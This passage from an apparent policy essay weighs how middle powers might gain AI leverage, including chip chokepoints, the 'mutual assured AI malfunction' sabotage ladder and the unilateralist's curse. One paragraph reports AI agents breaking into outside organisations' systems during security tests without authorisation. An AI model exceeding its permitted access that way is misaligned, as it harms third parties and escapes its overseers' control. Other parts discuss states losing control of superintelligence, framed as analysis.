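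Others propose looser forms of pooling. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a club that would share costs and pursue alternatives to current AI methods. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution named after the European physics laboratory. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more generally that middle powers can preserve a meaningful choice only by acting together.

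Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, but uses the term to mean a country's ability to influence and deploy AI in its own interests, which is less than full independence. It even considers alignment with one superpower the most coherent route for many countries, which would commit fully to American or Chinese technology in return for guaranteed access.

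The table compares three of these approaches with nuclear arrangements. Ward-Jackson and McBride make the comparison with Japan themselves. The other two comparisons are interpretations that the proposers did not make.

| Approach | Nuclear counterpart | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI latency | Japan's civil nuclear industry | The fallback is too old or arrives too late |
| Joint frontier project | A common European force | A partner leaves, or the partners cannot agree |
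| Alignment with a superpower | The American nuclear guarantee | The guarantor withdraws access |

### Obsolescence and expense

McNamara's prediction that small forces would become obsolete applies more strongly to AI than to submarines. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz estimated in mid-2026 that GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was five to six months behind the strongest models released by American companies. He based this partly on a programming test, in which GLM 5.2 scored between two Anthropic models released in February and April. The gap may differ for other tasks. A country that relied on open-weight models would also need Chinese or American developers to keep publishing them.

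As with Polaris and the Moscow Criterion, whether a model is obsolete depends on its purpose. A six-month-old model may be adequate for translating documents or running a tax office but inadequate for finding a software flaw before an attacker with a newer model does. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They argue that a middle power should base its choice on this premium and the speed of progress.

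In the future Ward-Jackson and McBride call "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap to the frontier is large. Leading companies prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Latency would work badly there, since distillation is one of the methods they rely on. If the gap stays small, latency could be enough, but being cut off from the frontier would also do less harm.

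The expense is harder for middle powers to overcome. Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate that a fully sovereign European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion over a decade, or about $30 billion a year. That is roughly twice what Britain spends annually on its nuclear enterprise. The technology news site Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 at about $725 billion, much of it for AI data centres. Europe could afford $30 billion a year, but that is about 4 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend.

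Unlike spending on a missile submarine, spending on AI can also produce a return in peacetime. Engineers who would adapt models in an emergency can work on hospitals or factories in the meantime. This argument favours latent capability over a frontier project, because the world's second-best model may find few customers. Leicht notes that even xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been renting computers to Anthropic.

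### What could a middle power threaten?

In AI, middle powers could threaten to cut off parts of the chip supply chain, which is less drastic than the attack on Soviet cities that McNamara considered suicidal for a small power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies supply other essential materials, components and manufacturing. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider leverage over such chokepoints valuable in almost every future they examine. The forum post *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests this leverage might work because the United States needs these countries' help to stay ahead of China.

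A Dutch threat to stop selling chip-making machines is more believable than a nuclear threat, because carrying it out would cost the Netherlands a great deal of money but would not destroy the country. The Dutch government could also begin with small steps, such as delaying licences or maintenance, much as Schelling imagined a government gradually raising the risk of war.

But the effect would be slow. Anthropic disabled its models on the day it received the American order, whereas a chip factory can keep using the machines it already has. Washington could also retaliate directly against ASML, which depends on American parts, including light sources made in California. It could threaten to withdraw military protection too, and a government that fears Russia more than losing an AI model would probably give way.

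Several countries with separate chokepoints could create something like the complication effect. If four governments each had a 10 per cent chance of withholding supplies, and their decisions were unrelated, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 34 per cent (1 − 0.9^4). A single refusal could disrupt advanced chip production, which needs every stage of the supply chain. But the four governments would be easier to divide than a single bloc, because Washington could offer each a separate bargain, as Leicht expects it to do with members of a joint project.

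### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Neither a fallback model nor a delay in chip supplies would reliably stop a superpower that was close to AI dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a stronger deterrent against building superintelligence, which Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, defines as a system that exceeds human abilities in all strategically important domains. They argue that rivals would see a state's attempt to build one as a threat to their survival, because the state could either use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

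Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it was complete. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. They describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spies collect information about the project.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly damage training data, the model or the chips.
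3. Cyberattacks openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower steps to be enough, and think the threat alone may persuade governments not to start such a project. To reduce the danger of a wider war, they recommend that states explain their escalation ladders to one another, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Inspectors could distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial services, perhaps by using AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

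The nuclear comparison is imperfect because retaliation follows an attack, while sabotage has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. The proposal is closer to past attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied sabotage of the German programme in the Second World War and American cyber operations against the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These cases show that governments are willing to attempt sabotage, but sabotage did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

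### Can rivals see the danger in time?

Sabotage can deter only if rivals notice a dangerous project before it is finished. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, but they cannot detect a better training method that runs on existing computers. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also stresses that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas AI improves gradually and governments may disagree about when it becomes intolerable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that rivals must be able to interrupt progress early enough to prevent a smarter-than-human system.

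In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer some of their critics. They say that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones. This makes it plausible that states would try to sabotage a threatening project, but it does not show that they would recognise one in time. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence. That reply is unlikely to calm a government that considers its own project harmless and finds its data centre under attack.

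*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but warns of military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects against hackers and insiders, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Physical attacks on data centres are already happening. Gupta describes drone strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

Two RAND publications offer gentler alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that expects to survive a rival's temporary lead has less reason to attack first, much as a country whose hidden submarines would survive a nuclear strike has less reason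 to strike first. Resilience would not help if the first superintelligence gave its owner permanent control, the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

### More saboteurs and more false alarms

Under their proposal, a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Having more rivals would therefore make sabotage more likely, much as having more nuclear decision centres makes retaliation more likely, but it would also create more opportunities for a mistake.

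Suppose there are 100 large AI projects, of which 10 are real bids for dominance and 90 are harmless. A moderately capable rival has a 30 per cent chance of detecting and stopping each real bid, and a 2 per cent chance of attacking each harmless project by mistake. The table shows the average results if the rivals act independently. All the figures are invented.

| States able to sabotage | Real bids stopped (of 10) | Harmless projects attacked (of 90) |
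|---|---|---|
| One moderately capable rival | 3 | 2 |
| Five moderately capable rivals | 8 | 9 |
| One highly capable rival (90 per cent) | 9 | 2 |
| The highly capable rival and four moderate ones | 10 | 9 |

Extra saboteurs help considerably if none of them is very effective. If one rival can already stop nearly every real bid, four more prevent less than one additional bid on average and cause about seven more mistaken attacks. China and America's ability to disrupt each other's projects would therefore matter more than whether Britain or France could do so as well. More saboteurs would also make covert attacks harder to attribute, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. Sharing intelligence could reduce mistakes, but several governments might make the same mistake if they all trust the same faulty report.

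A state does not need frontier AI of its own to take part. Britain and France already have intelligence services, cyber forces and long-range missiles. A middle power that started a frontier project would create a new target. McNamara's warning about pre-emption is more serious for AI than it now is for nuclear weapons, because Britain can hide a submarine in the Atlantic but a large data centre is visible from space. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a standard one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

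### Weapons that deter unused and systems in constant use

A nuclear weapon deters while it stays in storage or on patrol, and its owner hopes never to fire it. Frontier AI is useful only when people train it, run it and connect it to other systems, so an accident is possible throughout its working life. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Nobody had authorised the agents to go beyond the test environments.

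These were experienced, well-funded laboratories. A middle power hurrying to catch up might take less care, although its models would probably be less capable and so less dangerous. Its caution would matter more as it approached the frontier, which it would have to reach to qualify as an independent AI decision centre.

Separate decisions also have a different effect when the choice is whether to release a system. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when several well-meaning actors each judge whether an action would be beneficial, and any one of them can carry it out alone. Because their judgements contain errors, the most optimistic actor effectively decides, and the group acts more often than it should.

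Suppose an AI system is too dangerous to release, and each of five centres has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5). To lower that overall chance to 5 per cent, each centre would have to reduce its chance of error to about 1 per cent. If all five used the same tests and made the same mistakes, the overall chance would stay at 5 per cent. Competition could raise it above 23 per cent, because a government that expects a rival to release a similar system may see little point in waiting.

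Having several independent decision centres raises the chance that at least one of them acts. That made them attractive for nuclear deterrence, but it is a problem with a dangerous AI system. An actor that publishes the system's weights also makes the decision for everyone else, because nobody can recall the copies.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position defer to the group, for example by discussing the evidence or voting. If three of the five centres had to agree to a release, the chance of a wrong one would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Deadlock is the weakness of a common nuclear force, but here it would only leave a dangerous AI system unreleased, though the same rule could delay useful systems. The harder problem is that the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted.

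Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any one actor can block something that benefits everyone. Rivals that can sabotage AI projects are in this position. Having many independent centres can therefore lead both to the release of too many dangerous systems and to the sabotage of too many harmless ones.

### Several centres as a check on abuse

Reducing the number of centres is also dangerous, because a government with a monopoly on frontier AI could abuse it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime" built on AI surveillance, and Leicht doubts that rational economic incentives constrain the present American administration. Other centres could expose the abuse, help its victims or offer them another supplier of AI.

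Whether this outweighs the curse depends partly on how many centres already exist. Suppose that a single centre has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic system and, separately, a 20 per cent chance of abusing its monopoly, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The chance of at least one disaster is 24 per cent. A second centre raises the risk of release to just under 10 per cent, so the total risk falls if it also cuts the risk of abuse from 20 to below about 16 per cent, which seems a modest requirement. With five centres, the risk of abuse would have to fall below 2 per cent.

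The United States and China are already two centres, so a European one would be at least the third. Europe could also help check abuse without being able to release frontier systems itself. Open-weight models, control over chip supplies and the right to inspect data centres would each give it some influence, with less risk of adding another careless developer.

Some advocates of international limits on AI want only a few governments to make the decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, initially the only members of its executive council. States with significant power or leverage over AI could join later, but a small membership would make the agreement more responsive. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise argues that restraint becomes harder as AI development spreads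 to more countries, because each additional developer has to be satisfied.

Middle powers can use their influence to seek limits on AI instead of joining the race. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), 20 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the group, and Britain did not sign. A former British defence secretary, writing for RUSI, goes further and argues that Britain's AI sovereignty depends on prohibiting anyone from building superintelligence, which Britain cannot do without the consent of Washington and Beijing.
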